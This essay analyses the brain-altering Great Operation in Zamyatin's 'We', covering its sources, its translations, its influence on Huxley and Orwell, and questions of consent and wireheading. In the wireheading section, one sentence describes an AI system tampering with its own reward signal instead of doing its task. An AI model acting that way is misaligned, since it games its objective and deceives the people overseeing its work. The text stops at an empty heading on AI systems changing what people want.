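# The Great Operation in Zamyatin's We: removing imagination to guarantee contentment

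## The novel and what the Great Operation does

The Great Operation is a compulsory medical treatment in *We*, one of the first modern dystopian novels, which the Russian writer Yevgeny Zamyatin wrote in 1920 and 1921. Doctors destroy the centre of imagination in the patient's brain with three doses of X-rays. The rulers of the novel's future state want every citizen to have the operation because they believe that they have nearly solved the problem of human happiness and that imagination is the remaining obstacle. The operation is a threat throughout the last ten chapters.

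Zamyatin (1884–1937) was a naval engineer who studied shipbuilding at the Polytechnic in St Petersburg and later taught there. He spent about two years of the First World War in England, supervising the construction of icebreakers. He had also been a Bolshevik, and the tsarist authorities arrested and exiled him for it. After 1917, according to the Los Angeles Times' *One-man rebellion*, he soon came to loathe the authoritarian habits of Lenin's new government.

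Panova recounts in *Замятин против Хлебникова* ("Zamyatin against Khlebnikov") that Soviet censors banned the novel and Soviet critics branded it a pamphlet against the building of socialism. She also notes that some sources date the writing to 1919–1921, while others have Zamyatin still at work in 1922. Because of the ban, the book came out first in English, published in 1924 by E. P. Dutton of New York in a translation by Gregory Zilboorg, with the author's name spelled Zamiatin. In his foreword to Zamiatin's *We* (1924), Zilboorg quotes the author's description of it as "the funniest and most earnest thing I have written". The first full Russian text was published in 1952, again in New York, according to the New Statesman (2021). Zamyatin had gone into exile in 1931 and was long dead by then. No edition appeared in the Soviet Union until 1988.

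The novel is set in the One State ("United State" in Zilboorg), a city of glass that conquered the earth a thousand years before the story opens. A Green Wall, also of glass, shuts out the forests and animals beyond. The ruler is the Benefactor, or "Well-Doer". Citizens are called Numbers. Each goes by a letter and some figures, wears a grey-blue uniform, and follows a Table of Hours that sets when everyone wakes, works, walks and eats, and even requires fifty chews for each mouthful. A secret police, the Guardians, watches them through transparent walls. They have two free hours a day, which slightly embarrass the loyal narrator. He admits that the State has not yet found an exact solution to happiness, and trusts that the Table will one day include those two hours as well.

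That narrator is D-503, a 32-year-old mathematician who is building the *Integral*, a spaceship meant to bring the One State's kind of happiness to other planets, by force if persuasion fails. The novel is his journal, which he begins as praise of the One State for the ship to carry. He falls in love with I-330, a woman who smokes, mocks the rules and tells him that no revolution is the last. She belongs to the Mephi, an underground movement trying to bring down the One State, and she needs his ship. D-503 starts to dream and to lie. He illegally fathers a child with another woman, O-90, and agrees to help the Mephi seize the *Integral* on its trial flight. The Guardians find out and the attempt fails. The Mephi still blow up the Green Wall, and fighting spreads through the city. During the fighting, the authorities catch D-503 and operate on him, and he tells the Benefactor everything he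 knows. The journal ends with part of the city still in revolt, so the reader never learns who wins.

### From a doctor's outburst to an order for everyone

The idea of the operation first appears in Record 16, well before the State adopts it ("Record" is Zilboorg's word for a chapter). D-503 goes to the Medical Bureau because he cannot sleep and has dreams. A thin doctor tells him that a soul seems to have formed in him and that the condition is incurable. The doctor compares the change to heat softening a mirror. An ordinary mirror reflects whatever passes in front of it, but things would sink into the softened surface and stay there, so a person who once heard a drop of water fall would go on hearing it. When D-503 asks why he should have a soul when nobody else does, the doctor replies that people have shoulder blades but no wings, because wings are for flying and humanity has already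 arrived where it wanted to go.

A second doctor, short and heavy, overhears and is furious. He considers a soul an infection and warns that cholera will be back next. He has told his colleague before that they ought to operate on the whole population and "simply extirpate the centre for fancy". ("Fancy" is Zilboorg's translation of the Russian *fantaziya*, imagination.) He puts on X-ray spectacles, studies D-503's brain through the skull, and asks whether D-503 would agree to an extirpation, which he says might help to prevent an epidemic. The thin doctor makes the excuse that D-503 is building the *Integral*. In the next chapter D-503 finds the thin doctor in a tunnel with I-330, so the doctor had his own reasons to keep D-503 as he was.

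Fifteen chapters later, the outburst has become policy. In a front-page announcement in the State newspaper (Record 31), the writers compare the Numbers to machines. They argue that every spark of a dynamo is pure reason and every stroke of a piston a syllogism, and that the same reason is at work in the Numbers. The Numbers also share the machines' steady rhythm, having grown up on the system of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed and standardised the movements of factory workers. Unlike the Numbers, however, machines have no imagination. Nobody has seen a pump cylinder smile dreamily at work or heard a crane sigh at night. The Guardians have lately seen such smiles and heard such sighs among the Numbers, so the writers conclude that the Numbers are ill.

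This argument is thin. The writers take the machine as the measure of perfection in the first line, so any difference between a person and a machine has to count as a defect. The sighs are the only sign that anyone is unhappy, and nothing connects them with imagination except that machines show neither. The writers also rely on imagination to condemn it, calling it a worm, then a fever, then the last barricade on the road to happiness, all within a few lines.

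The cure rests on what the announcement calls the latest discovery of State science, that the centre of imagination is "a miserable little nervous knot" low in the frontal lobe of the brain. Three X-ray treatments of the knot will rid the patient of imagination, and "Forever!" follows on its own line. The announcement ends by urging old and young to hurry to the auditoriums, where the Numbers normally hear lectures. It mentions no penalty for staying away.

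Zamyatin shows the first day of the Operation mostly from outside. D-503, at this point overjoyed at the news, passes an auditorium and looks in through the glass wall. A Number lies on a white table with bare soles sticking out from under the sheet, doctors bend over the head, and someone holds out a syringe. A group of people stands with their foreheads against the glass. D-503 asks what they are waiting for, one of them asks him the same question, and he leaves. Later that day U-, who works in a school and keeps the desk in his building, tells him that the staff led the children to the operation in one herd and had to bind them with ropes afterwards. She adds that one must love without pity.

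On the second day (Record 32), the first adult patients, about fifty of them, come out into the street under a banner that reads "We are the first! We have already been operated upon!" D-503 thinks the word "people" no longer fits them and calls them human-like tractors. They push through the crowd so heavily that he is sure they would push through a tree or a house the same way. Then they link arms, form a ring around the bystanders and drive them towards the open doors of the auditorium. Somebody screams, and the crowd breaks out through the gap left beside the wall. The first use of force against adults that D-503 witnesses comes from patients, before any law requires the treatment.

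The law arrives on the third morning (Record 33), two days after the invitation. A new front page announces that all work will stop the next day and that all Numbers must come for the operation. Those who fail to come will be sent to the Machine of the Benefactor, which the State uses to execute people. The scale is enormous. In an early chapter of a later English translation, posted online as Zamyatin's *We* (2013), D-503 puts the population at ten million and the number of auditoriums at 1,500. Zamyatin does not give a figure per hall, but if every hall were in use, each would have to take nearly 6,700 patients in a day.

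The plan meets resistance. On the appointed day D-503 sees a banner with the words "Down with the Operation!" and hears I-330 speaking against it to a crowd in an underground station. A day or so later the Wall comes down. D-503 escapes treatment until one evening when he is finishing his journal in a station washroom, beside a man who has just calculated that the universe is finite, and hears boots on the stairs. In Record 40, the final chapter, D-503 briefly reports that the authorities took everyone there who had no certificate of operation to the nearest auditorium, tied them to tables and operated. He says he went to the Benefactor the next day and told him all he knew about "the enemies of happiness".

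That evening he sits beside the Benefactor and watches an interrogation. Guards put I-330 under a glass Bell and pump out the air until her eyes close, then revive her with electrodes and begin again. They do this three times, and she does not speak. Many of the prisoners brought in with her start talking after the first round. All of them are to die the next day. D-503 calls I-330 "that woman", observes that her teeth are sharp, white and very pretty, and finds the others "more honest".

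### What the patient loses

The novel is less straightforward than short accounts of it, which tend to reduce all this to brain surgery that removes the emotions and so makes D-503 betray the woman he loves.

In Record 16, the heavy doctor insists that only surgery will help. Fifteen chapters later, the State offers radiation. Its official name is the "Operation", and the tables, sheets and white coats fit that name, but no one in the book describes a scalpel or an opened skull. D-503 glimpses a syringe that may hold an anaesthetic, but he does not know what is in it, and he never describes what happened to him on the table.

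The operation targets only imagination. Neither the doctor nor the newspaper proposes to remove love, pity or grief. In Record 36, however, the Benefactor tells D-503 that the blessed in paradise have had the operation on their centre of fancy and know no desire, pity or love. Readers have to judge how far this is true of the Numbers from the patients, chiefly from D-503's last entry. He opens it with the barometer reading, 760 mm, and can hardly believe that he wrote the preceding pages or ever felt what is in them. From now on, he writes, there will be "no absurd metaphors, no feelings,—only facts".

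His own sentences do not fully support this. Just after renouncing metaphor, he uses one, explaining that a splinter has come out of his head. He cannot stop smiling. He regrets that so many Numbers have betrayed Reason, and he *hopes* that his side will win, then corrects himself and says he is certain. Some feeling remains, or at least the vocabulary of feeling, but he has lost everything that tied him to a particular person. When I-330 throws back her head and half closes her eyes under the Bell, he writes that this "reminded me of something" but does not pursue the thought. A few chapters earlier, remembering the same gesture from her bed had tormented him. He must still know the facts about her, because he has just reported them to the Benefactor.

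This suggests that Zamyatin meant imagination broadly, as whatever lets absent or merely possible things matter to someone. O-90 is the best evidence for this. She begs D-503 to save her from the operation because she spends her nights in the dark thinking about her unborn child and what he will look like, and if the doctors cure her she will have nothing to live for. She is afraid of losing her mental picture of the child, and her love for him would go with it. D-503 uses a different word. Looking back at his earlier reluctance, he blames "my illness,—my soul", which recalls the thin doctor's diagnosis.

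He does not much resemble the tractors of Record 32 either. He writes clear prose, follows an interrogation and keeps track of the fighting. It is unclear from the text why he differs from them. The tractors may be how he saw other people from the street when he was frightened and could still imagine things. Or Zamyatin may have wanted a monstrous crowd in one chapter and a chilling voice in another, and not worried about making them consistent.

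Summaries of the novel mislead most about the betrayal. In Record 39, before anyone has operated on him, D-503 goes voluntarily to the Bureau of Guardians to confess. The Benefactor has told him that the Mephi wanted him only as the builder of the *Integral*, and I-330's last visit has left him believing it. He tells the whole story to S-, the Guardian who has shadowed him throughout the book, including the false medical certificates, the underground corridors, and what he saw beyond the Wall. S- then reminds D-503 that he saw S- there too. D-503 has confessed to one of the rebels, and he runs away.

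The operation removes D-503's struggle over informing. He already wanted to inform, but this doesn't show that he would have done so without the operation, since he had fled from the Benefactor without giving a name and made no second attempt after the fiasco with S-. In Record 39 he compared himself to Abraham with the knife raised over his son. A day later, in the last chapter, he gives up the same people in a single sentence, between the tables in the auditorium and the interrogation, and writes, "Why before it seemed hard for me to go, I cannot understand".

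### Two translations, and the comparison with lobotomy

Several details of the operation depend on which English version a reader picks up.

| Passage | Zilboorg's Zamiatin | The later Zamyatin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the treatment removes | "fancy" | "imagination" |
| Where it is in the brain | lower region of the frontal lobe | area of the pons Varolii |
| What the heavy doctor asks of D-503 | to let him operate | to let himself be preserved in alcohol |
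| When the children are tied | "afterward" | "there", at the operation |

The doctor's request affects how the thin doctor's remark should be read. In Zilboorg's version D-503 is offered the operation fifteen chapters early, reflects that he would once have accepted, and stays silent. The thin doctor then says that the operation would interfere with work on the *Integral*, which could be read as admitting that an engineer needs his imagination. In the other version the doctor only wants to preserve D-503 as a specimen in a jar, so the remark about interfering with the ship is a joke. Any argument that the One State knowingly gives up inventiveness in exchange for contentment should not rely on this line.

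"Afterward" suggests that the treatment left the children agitated or unmanageable, while "there" suggests that they fought it. The second reading fits Record 40 better, since the operators there tie the adults down before operating.

Some discussions of the book call the operation a "fantasiectomy." Neither translation uses the word in the doctors' scene or the newspaper announcement, where a technical name would belong. Both use plain phrases about extirpating or cutting out the imagination, so if a translator coined the word, it was a different one.

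The Operation is most often compared to lobotomy, and the location of the "knot" affects that comparison. The pons is part of the brainstem, far from the frontal lobes. A translator is unlikely to have invented such an odd location for the imagination, so Zilboorg probably changed it to the frontal lobe. The change happens to make the novel seem to predict lobotomy, which began about fourteen years after Zamyatin finished the book. In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz and the surgeon Almeida Lima began operating on the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients in Lisbon, and Walter Freeman and James Watts followed in the United States in 1936. Brain surgery for mental illness was older than the novel, since the Swiss psychiatrist Gottlieb Burckhardt had cut pieces of cortex out of six asylum patients around 1890.

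The Great Operation most resembles lobotomy in its results. Lobotomy left many patients calmer, with flatter emotions and little initiative, and their doctors often considered this a success. The procedures have less in common. Lobotomists destroyed nerve fibres connecting the frontal lobes to the rest of the brain, working through holes in the skull or, later, through the eye sockets. Their patients had a psychiatric diagnosis, whereas the One State uses a newspaper to declare its entire population ill. Moniz and Freeman also did not claim to have found a centre of imagination that could be removed without impairing anything else. The Great Operation is closer in technique to radiosurgery, which destroys a small target inside the brain with focused radiation and without opening the skull. The Swedish neurosurgeon Lars Leksell introduced radiosurgery in 1951, and his first apparatus used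 X-rays.

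## Sources of the idea and the novel's influence on Huxley and Orwell

The closest precedent for the Great Operation is a joke in *The New Utopia* (1891), by the English humorist Jerome K. Jerome. The narrator goes home from a lavish dinner with socialist friends, sleeps for a thousand years and wakes in a city where everyone is equal. Everyone wears grey trousers and a tunic, with a metal number on the collar instead of a name, odd for men and even for women. Officials wash people twice a day so that none are cleaner than others. Surgeons cut an arm or a leg off any man much bigger and stronger than average. When the narrator asks what happens to an exceptionally clever man, his guide says that they have not come across one for some time, but that when they do, "we perform a surgical operation upon the head", which softens the brain to the average level.

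Jerome's surgeons operate on the few people who are too clever, so that nobody will stand above anybody else. He never mentions imagination, although some accounts of *We* describe his patients as having too much of it. The One State operates on everyone, to prevent unhappiness. In both works, a government solves a political problem by operating on people's heads. The settings also share many details, such as odd numbers for men and even numbers for women.

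The debt to Jerome is an inference from these likenesses, but an earlier work by Zamyatin strengthens it. Curtis's biography of Zamyatin, *The Englishman from Lebedian’* (2013), describes the *Fairytales about Fita*, four attacks on Lenin that Zamyatin started publishing within weeks of the October Revolution. Fita is a balding creature born from a pile of papers in a police basement. He makes all citizens live in a barracks, with shaved heads, identical grey uniforms and numbered metal badges. Finally, he decrees that everyone, himself included, must become equally moronic in the name of happiness and equality. His city closely resembles Jerome's, except that he levels minds by decree rather than surgery and adds happiness to the reasons for doing so. In *We*, written a couple of years later, happiness is the main reason, and doctors perform the operation, as they do in Jerome's story.

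The idea of imagination as an illness may have a more personal origin. In 1906 Zamyatin, aged 22 and just out of three months' solitary confinement in St Petersburg, wrote to a girl he had recently met that he was sitting alone with his books and his fantasies. He wondered how anyone could cure a sick man who did not want medicine, and asked, "Is it necessary to be treated?" Curtis thinks he mostly wanted to impress her. The letter is hardly a plan for the novel, but the sick man in it resembles D-503, who suspects that his imagination is a disease and does not want to lose it.

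### Dostoevsky, Wells and Taylor

The Benefactor's justification for the Operation is older than Jerome. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells a story in which Christ returns to Seville during the Inquisition. The Grand Inquisitor arrests him and explains that freedom made people miserable, so the Church has relieved them of it and made them happy. In Record 36 the Benefactor gives D-503 a very similar speech, claiming that people have always longed for someone to tell them what happiness is and chain them to it. A critic in The New York Review of Books calls the Benefactor "very obviously a descendant" of the Inquisitor, and Parrinder (1973), in *Imagining the Future*, finds in *We* a restatement of Dostoevsky's opposition between freedom and happiness. Both critics infer the debt from the text, but there is some circumstantial support for it, since in 1920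 Zamyatin also finished a play about the Inquisition, set in Seville like Ivan's story.

The Inquisitor, however, leaves human nature unchanged and relies on people's weakness, ruling them with bread, miracles and authority. Zamyatin could have found a reason to go further in Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), which the New Statesman treats as the founding text of dystopian fiction. Its narrator insists that people will choose conflict and suffering over a perfectly rational happiness, simply to stay free. He predicts that if scientists ever tabulated every human wish, a man would go mad on purpose to be rid of his reason. He also mocks the formula "two times two makes four", and in Record 12 D-503 admires a poem praising the same sum, which is probably not a coincidence. The Operation makes sense as a government's reply to the underground man, since its doctors look for the part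 of the brain that produces his perversity instead of arguing with it.

Zamyatin knew H. G. Wells's books thoroughly. Parrinder records that Zamyatin supervised a series of Wells translations between 1918 and 1926 and published an essay, *Herbert Wells*, in 1922. The details he took from the books can only be inferred. The critic Mark Hillegas, whose findings Parrinder summarises, traced the apartment blocks, the dictatorship, the wall against nature and the museum-like old house to *The Time Machine*, *When the Sleeper Wakes* and "A Story of the Days to Come". The last of these also contains a procedure close to the Operation. In its opening chapter, "The Cure for Love", a father pays a hypnotist to make his daughter forget the man she loves, and she then fails to recognise her lover. The lover finds the hypnotist and forces him to reverse the treatment, but nobody in *We* can reverse the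 Operation.

Critics often class *We* among the novels that reject Wells. Parrinder objects that Zamyatin admired Wells as a fellow heretic and a socialist, and considered him the most contemporary of writers. These views are compatible, since Zamyatin could dislike Wells's tidy futures and still learn from him how to construct an imagined future.

The novel's debt to Frederick Winslow Taylor is explicit. D-503 cannot understand how the ancients filled whole libraries with books on Kant and hardly noticed Taylor. Zamyatin had also seen the wartime mechanisation of English industry for himself, and in Russia enthusiasts such as Aleksei Gastev were promoting Taylor's methods to Soviet workers. The State newspaper declares the Numbers ill because they lack the steady rhythm of a machine, a standard that comes from Taylor. He had also advised factory owners to move as much brain work as possible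 off the shop floor and into a planning office, and the One State's doctors apply that advice surgically by removing the Numbers' imagination.

None of these four writers proposed removing the imagination in particular. As far as the evidence goes, that was Zamyatin's own contribution.

### Did Huxley read *We*?

The argument over whether Aldous Huxley drew on *We* began with Orwell's *Freedom and Happiness (Review of ‘We’ by Yevgeny Zamyatin)*, which the London weekly *Tribune* published on 4 January 1946. Orwell wrote that Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) "must be partly derived" from *We*, and believed that nobody had pointed this out before. He argued that in both books the primitive human spirit rebels against a rationalised, mechanised, painless world. He also found the atmosphere similar and thought that both stories took place about six hundred years in the future, which is true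 of Huxley's novel but not of *We*, where the One State is already a thousand years old.

Huxley denied that *We* had influenced *Brave New World*. In a 1962 letter to Christopher Collins, who was studying Zamyatin, he said he had written the book as a reaction to Wells's utopias, long before he had heard of *We*.

Huxley could have read *We*, since English and French translations both existed in the 1920s, although Curtis notes that the French one attracted almost no attention. He might also have forgotten reading it, because his later recollections were a little unreliable. In a May 1962 address on utopias, Huxley (1963) recalled starting *Brave New World* as a parody of Wells's *Men Like Gods*, but he dated Wells's novel to 1930, seven years too late.

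But Huxley's denial is probably true, and evidence from the time supports it. In a 1931 letter he described his subject as "the horror of the Wellsian utopia". Meckier, in *Aldous Huxley's Americanization of the Brave New World typescript*, traced the revisions Huxley made between May and August of that year and concluded that the book began as a satire on Wells's future and turned increasingly against Henry Ford as Huxley wrote in more insults. Orwell had linked *Brave New World* to Wells in *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937), before he knew that *We* existed. Zamyatin was editing Wells while he worked on *We*, so he and Huxley could easily have arrived at similar cities without reading each other. *Brave New World* also has no equivalent of the Operation, the most distinctive thing Huxley could have taken from *We*.

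In a 1973 *Playboy* interview, the American novelist Kurt Vonnegut said that the plot of *Player Piano* (1952) was "cheerfully ripped off" from *Brave New World*, whose plot Huxley had just as cheerfully ripped off from *We*. The remark is often quoted, but it is evidence only about *Player Piano*, because Vonnegut had no inside knowledge of what Huxley had read.

### What Orwell took from it

The novel's influence on Orwell is much clearer, because he read *We*, reviewed it and spent his last years trying to get it back into print. His brief summary of the Operation makes one mistake, saying that the authorities find the disease of imagination only in "some human beings". The rest is better than many later summaries, because Orwell noticed that the X-rays merely make it easy for D-503 to do what he has always known he ought to do, which is betray his confederates.

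Orwell thought *We* was less well put together than *Brave New World*, with a weak and episodic plot, but he preferred it. He complained that Huxley's rulers have no motive for ruling. They do not exploit anyone, act cruelly or hunger for power, so he could not believe that such a pointless society would last. In Zamyatin's novel he found human sacrifice, "cruelty as an end in itself" and the worship of a leader, which he considered the irrational side of totalitarianism. His main example was the public executions.

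The Operation fits awkwardly with Orwell's preference for *We* over *Brave New World*. He objects to Huxley's novel partly because drugs and conditioning have "solved" human nature in it, and the Operation is meant to solve it too. If the Operation worked on everyone, the Benefactor would have nobody left to execute, and the One State would be about as painless and pointless as Huxley's society, which Orwell could not believe in.

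Orwell began *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about two years after reading *We*. Some accounts give the gap as eight months, but that is roughly the time between his review of *We* and the start of his own novel. Curtis quotes a letter of 17 February 1944 in which Orwell thanks Gleb Struve, who taught Russian literature in London, for a book that had told him about *We*, and says he keeps making notes for a book of that kind himself. He borrowed the French translation that summer. So he had a long time to absorb *We*, but he had started planning his own book before he read it.

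Critics disagree about how much Orwell took from *We*. Deutscher (1955), in *1984*, makes the most sweeping claim, that Orwell borrowed the idea, the plot, the chief characters, the symbols and the whole climate of the story. The Benefactor resembles Big Brother, the Party's telescreens serve the same purpose as the glass walls in *We*, and in both books a forbidden love affair leads a timid man into an underground movement. Deutscher is careless with facts (he says Zamyatin wrote *We* as an émigré in Paris), but Zamyatin's biographer Alex Shane also considered the influence "beyond dispute". Robert Russell, who surveyed the criticism, saw no doubt about a general debt but reported that a minority of critics call the likenesses "entirely superficial". The minority have a point about the setting, since Deutscher himself traces much of Oceania to wartime Britain, from the food rationing to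 the Ministry of Information, but "superficial" is hard to defend as a description of the similarities in plot.

Deutscher is wrong that confession and the betrayal of the woman are the shocks that cure the hero in both novels. They cure Winston Smith, who breaks when he begs his torturers to put Julia in his place. In *We*, the X-rays cure D-503 before he betrays I-330, and she is the one tortured, though she does not give way. Orwell combined their fates in Winston, who is both tortured and cured.

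One moment in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* looks very like Zamyatin's Operation. O'Brien, the interrogator, has pads fixed to Winston's head, and a machine delivers a blinding flash. Winston feels as though someone had taken a piece out of his brain, and for perhaps thirty seconds he sincerely sees as many fingers as O'Brien tells him to. Then the effect wears off, and O'Brien goes back to using persuasion and pain.

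### Three ways of securing assent

| | *We* | *Brave New World* | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rulers alter | The capacity for imagination | Body and intelligence, then tastes and beliefs; mood, through the drug soma | Beliefs, memories and loyalties |
| When | After an imagination has formed, in adults and schoolchildren | Before birth and in childhood, with soma throughout adult life | In adulthood, after arrest |
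| Whether the subject resists | Some volunteer; the authorities tie others down | Embryos and infants cannot; nearly all adults take soma gladly | Yes, over a long imprisonment |
| Whether it can be undone | The State promises that it is permanent, and nobody recovers | The bodily changes cannot; conditioning occasionally fails; soma wears off | O'Brien says that it cannot, and Winston does not recover |

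The most important difference between *Brave New World* and *We* is when the state alters its citizens. Huxley's technicians starve lower-caste embryos of oxygen, nurses give babies electric shocks when they reach for books and flowers, and recorded voices repeat slogans to sleeping children. The work is finished before anyone is old enough to object. When it fails, as with the discontented Bernard Marx and Helmholtz Watson, the rulers send them to an island rather than try to remake them. Zamyatin's One State has also raised its citizens from childhood, under the Table of Hours, but they have started dreaming anyway. The Operation is meant to repair them, so it comes at the end of the novel, whereas Huxley opens with a tour of the hatchery.

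O'Brien also works on adults, but he insists that Winston surrender of his own free will and won't have him shot until he does, whereas Zamyatin's doctors only need D-503 to lie still. The rulers' reasons differ as well. When O'Brien asks why the Party wants power, Winston gives the Grand Inquisitor's answer, that most people prefer happiness to freedom and the Party rules for their good. The Benefactor would have accepted this answer, but O'Brien punishes Winston's stupidity with a jolt of pain and tells him that the Party wants power for its own sake.

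Huxley thought Orwell had picked the weaker method of control. In a letter to Orwell of 21 October 1949, reproduced in Intel Today's *On This day — Aldous Huxley Writes to George Orwell* (2022), he predicted that rulers would find infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs more efficient than "clubs and prisons". His reason, given in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), was that punishment stops unwanted behaviour for a while but does not permanently reduce the tendency behind it. In *The Ultimate Revolution*, a talk at Berkeley, Huxley (1962) still called Orwell's techniques out of date.

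Huxley's objection is strong against ordinary terror but weaker against O'Brien, who wants to change Winston's beliefs and tells him that what happens to him in the Ministry of Love is "for ever". Still, O'Brien has not destroyed everything, since a happy memory of his mother comes back to Winston in the last chapter and he has to dismiss it as false. The objection doesn't apply to the Operation, which is supposed to remove the source of the tendency in a single course of treatment. But the evidence that the effect lasts is a promise printed in a newspaper and one journal entry, written by a man only a day or so after his treatment.

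## Consent, contentment and wireheading

The Benefactor defends the Operation as something that people have always wanted. He makes his case in Record 36 of Zamiatin, after summoning D-503 by telephone, and begins by accepting the title of executioner. At the crucifixion, he argues, the men hammering in the nails had the harder part, and there would have been no tragedy without them. Christians also worshipped a God of love who burned unbelievers. Real love for humanity must therefore be cruel, just as fire must burn. This shows at most that a loving act can be cruel, so the Benefactor still has to explain why the Operation is a loving one. His explanation has four steps:

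1. People have always longed for someone to tell them what happiness is and then chain them to it.
2. They have pictured the result as paradise, where the blessed have no desires, no pity and no love.
3. The blessed are like this because they have had an operation on their centre of fancy.
4. The State now offers the same operation to the living, so it is giving people what they wanted.

D-503 cannot answer the Benefactor, because he used to think the same. But the first step of the Benefactor's argument is weaker than it sounds. Someone who wants to know what happiness is hopes to learn something, and someone who wants to be chained to it hopes not to lose it, so neither is asking to stop wanting things. The second step describes the blessed as having no desires and loving nobody, which misdescribes paradise, at least as most Christians have imagined it, because they believe the blessed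 love God and have what they desire.

His appeal to what people want also works against him. If people's wishes justify the Operation, the wishes of the crowd protesting it should count too. He could reply that the protesters want it deep down, but then nothing they said or did could show that they didn't.

The State's guiding principle, as Orwell put it, is that happiness and freedom are incompatible. O-90 is a counterexample. In Record 29 she is pregnant without permission and expects to be executed after the birth, yet she tells D-503 that she is "so happy", and that she walks about hearing nothing because she is listening to what is inside her. She may be the happiest Number in the book, and her happiness consists largely of imagining her future child, so she believes a cure would leave her nothing to live for. I-330 gets her beyond the Wall before the doctors can reach her.

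I-330 attacks the idea of happiness without desire on the day of the announcement (Record 31). D-503 arrives at her room talking excitedly about planets that have reached the summit of happiness, and about others where rational stones have formed an organised society. She suggests that stones are exactly what one would find at the summit. She argues that if desires are torture, then happiness means having none, and people were wrong to mark it with a plus sign. Absolute happiness should carry a "divine minus". D-503 stammers out the physical equivalent, absolute zero, and she agrees that minus 273 degrees is "a somewhat cool temperature". In the previous record she had told him that life depends on differences in temperature.

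She is mocking him, but the argument is sound. If happiness were only the absence of desire, nothing could be happier than a stone. But this doesn't refute a more modest defence of the Operation, which is that some desires hurt so much that a person might be better off without them. D-503, for example, had been thinking of suicide the night before.

She gives her other reply in the underground station (Record 35), where she tells the crowd to go up and be cured if they like, but she does not want other people to do her wanting for her: "I want to desire for myself." A heckler objects that wanting the impossible is like chasing a tail. She answers that anyone who caught the tail would swallow it, fall asleep and need a new one, and she compares this to an ass that walks only because a carrot hangs out of reach. The comparison is awkward for her, since somebody else hung the carrot to make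 the ass walk. Her main point is that she would object to the State choosing her desires even if it chose well, and this depends on neither the comparison nor any theory of happiness.

### D-503 before and after

D-503 changes his mind about the Operation several times. He says nothing when the heavy doctor first offers it. On the morning of the announcement he is overjoyed, like a condemned man who wakes to find that his execution was a dream. By the evening he is against it, because I-330 has pointed out that the doctors will cure him of her too. When she asks whether he doesn't want happiness, he feels two trains of logic collide in his head. He walks home believing that everyone else is saved and that he does not want to be. On the day set for the compulsory treatment, he wonders whether each person carries a pain that "can be removed only with his heart". After the Operation, he declares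 himself perfectly healthy and explains that smiling is the normal state of a normal human being.

His joy that morning was not informed consent, because the newspaper had described the Operation as a cure for an illness and he had not yet realised that having it would mean losing I-330. He refused as soon as she told him this. The refusal is probably the best candidate for his considered view, although she had her hands on his shoulders at the time and may have swayed him.

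D-503's approval after the Operation is poor evidence that it was good for him, because he would be about as likely to approve if it had been a disaster. Even if it had destroyed the best thing in his life, he could no longer care about what he had lost. His approval does show that his torment has stopped, which is worth something.

Psychiatric patients who are glad of their treatment are usually better able to judge it than D-503 is after the Operation. Someone who recovers from depression can often remember the illness and compare. D-503 finds his own journal hard to believe. He would also need imagination, which the Operation removed, to compare his new life with the one he would otherwise have had.

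A serious objection to discounting D-503's approval after the Operation is that upbringing and love also produce the values by which people judge them. People raised to love music, for example, are generally glad they were. D-503's upbringing in the One State made him rejoice at the announcement of the Operation, and his love for I-330 made him refuse it. He chose neither influence, and I-330 had her own reasons for winning him over. If his approval is suspect because the Operation helped cause it, then his refusal should be suspect too, since I-330 helped cause that.

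Consent alone does not determine whether a change of values is acceptable. Children cannot consent to their upbringing and nobody consents to falling in love, so some changes must be acceptable without it. Consent is also not always enough, since the first adult patients seem to have volunteered because of a newspaper's promises. It matters most when the authorities impose a change on an adult who understands it and has refused it.

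Reversibility does not settle the matter either. Love can fade, and the State promises that the Operation is permanent, but learning to read is also hard to undo and few people regret it. Being able to reverse the Operation would not have helped D-503 if he had to ask for the reversal himself, because he would have seen no reason to.

The best test of an influence is whether a person can still reconsider it afterwards. D-503 fell in love with a rebel despite his upbringing, and he went to the Guardians to denounce her even though he loved her. Both influences left him able to turn against them, which the Operation is meant to prevent. The difference is one of degree, though, because a strict enough upbringing can also leave people unable to picture another way of living, and the One State had relied on that for centuries.

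### Ten desires, six of them met

The State newspaper promises "hundred per-cent happiness", and a government could keep that promise without giving anyone anything. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires and six of them are met. If satisfaction is the share of her desires that are met, hers is 60 per cent. The government could raise it to 100 per cent by meeting the other four (10/10) or by deleting them (6/6), but deleting them gives her no more of what she wanted. Deleting nine desires and leaving one that is met would also give 100 per cent. Deleting all ten gives 0/0, which is undefined, so this measure does not count I-330's stones, which have no desires, as happy.

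A defender of the Operation could judge it by how many desires remain frustrated. That number falls to zero whether the government satisfies the desires or removes them. But by that measure, letting O-90 raise her child would be no better than making her stop wanting to, and very few parents would accept that.

The example favors the State, because the State's doctors cannot single out the four unmet desires. They destroy the imagination, which may also remove some of the desires that were being met.

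The same example separates the Operation from two other ways of making people feel content:

| | Desires she has | Desires met | Desires she believes are met | Satisfaction she feels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10 | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Meeting the other four | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| The Operation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Wireheading | 10 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Experience machine | 10 | 6 or fewer | 10 | 100% |

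Wireheading means getting the reward signal without the things that normally cause it. The idea goes back to experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner, whose rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their brains electrically. In AI research, the word also covers a system that tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. A wireheaded woman still has four unmet desires and may know it, but she feels as if she had none. Huxley's soma is closer to this than the Operation is.

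BLTC Research (1999), an organisation that wants to use biotechnology to end suffering, objects when critics call its programme wireheading. It distinguishes an electrical "external bypass" from a genetic change that would raise a person's usual mood and leave the full range of thought intact. The Operation fits neither category, because it needs no continuing stimulation but works by removing part of the patient's ability to think.

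The philosopher Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People who plug in float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and live through whatever they have chosen while believing it is real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not merely experience doing them. The machine gives people false beliefs without changing their desires, and the Operation does nearly the opposite. D-503's last entry is accurate, as far as the reader can tell, but he no longer wants the facts to be different, apart from hoping that his side wins.

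### AI systems that change what people want

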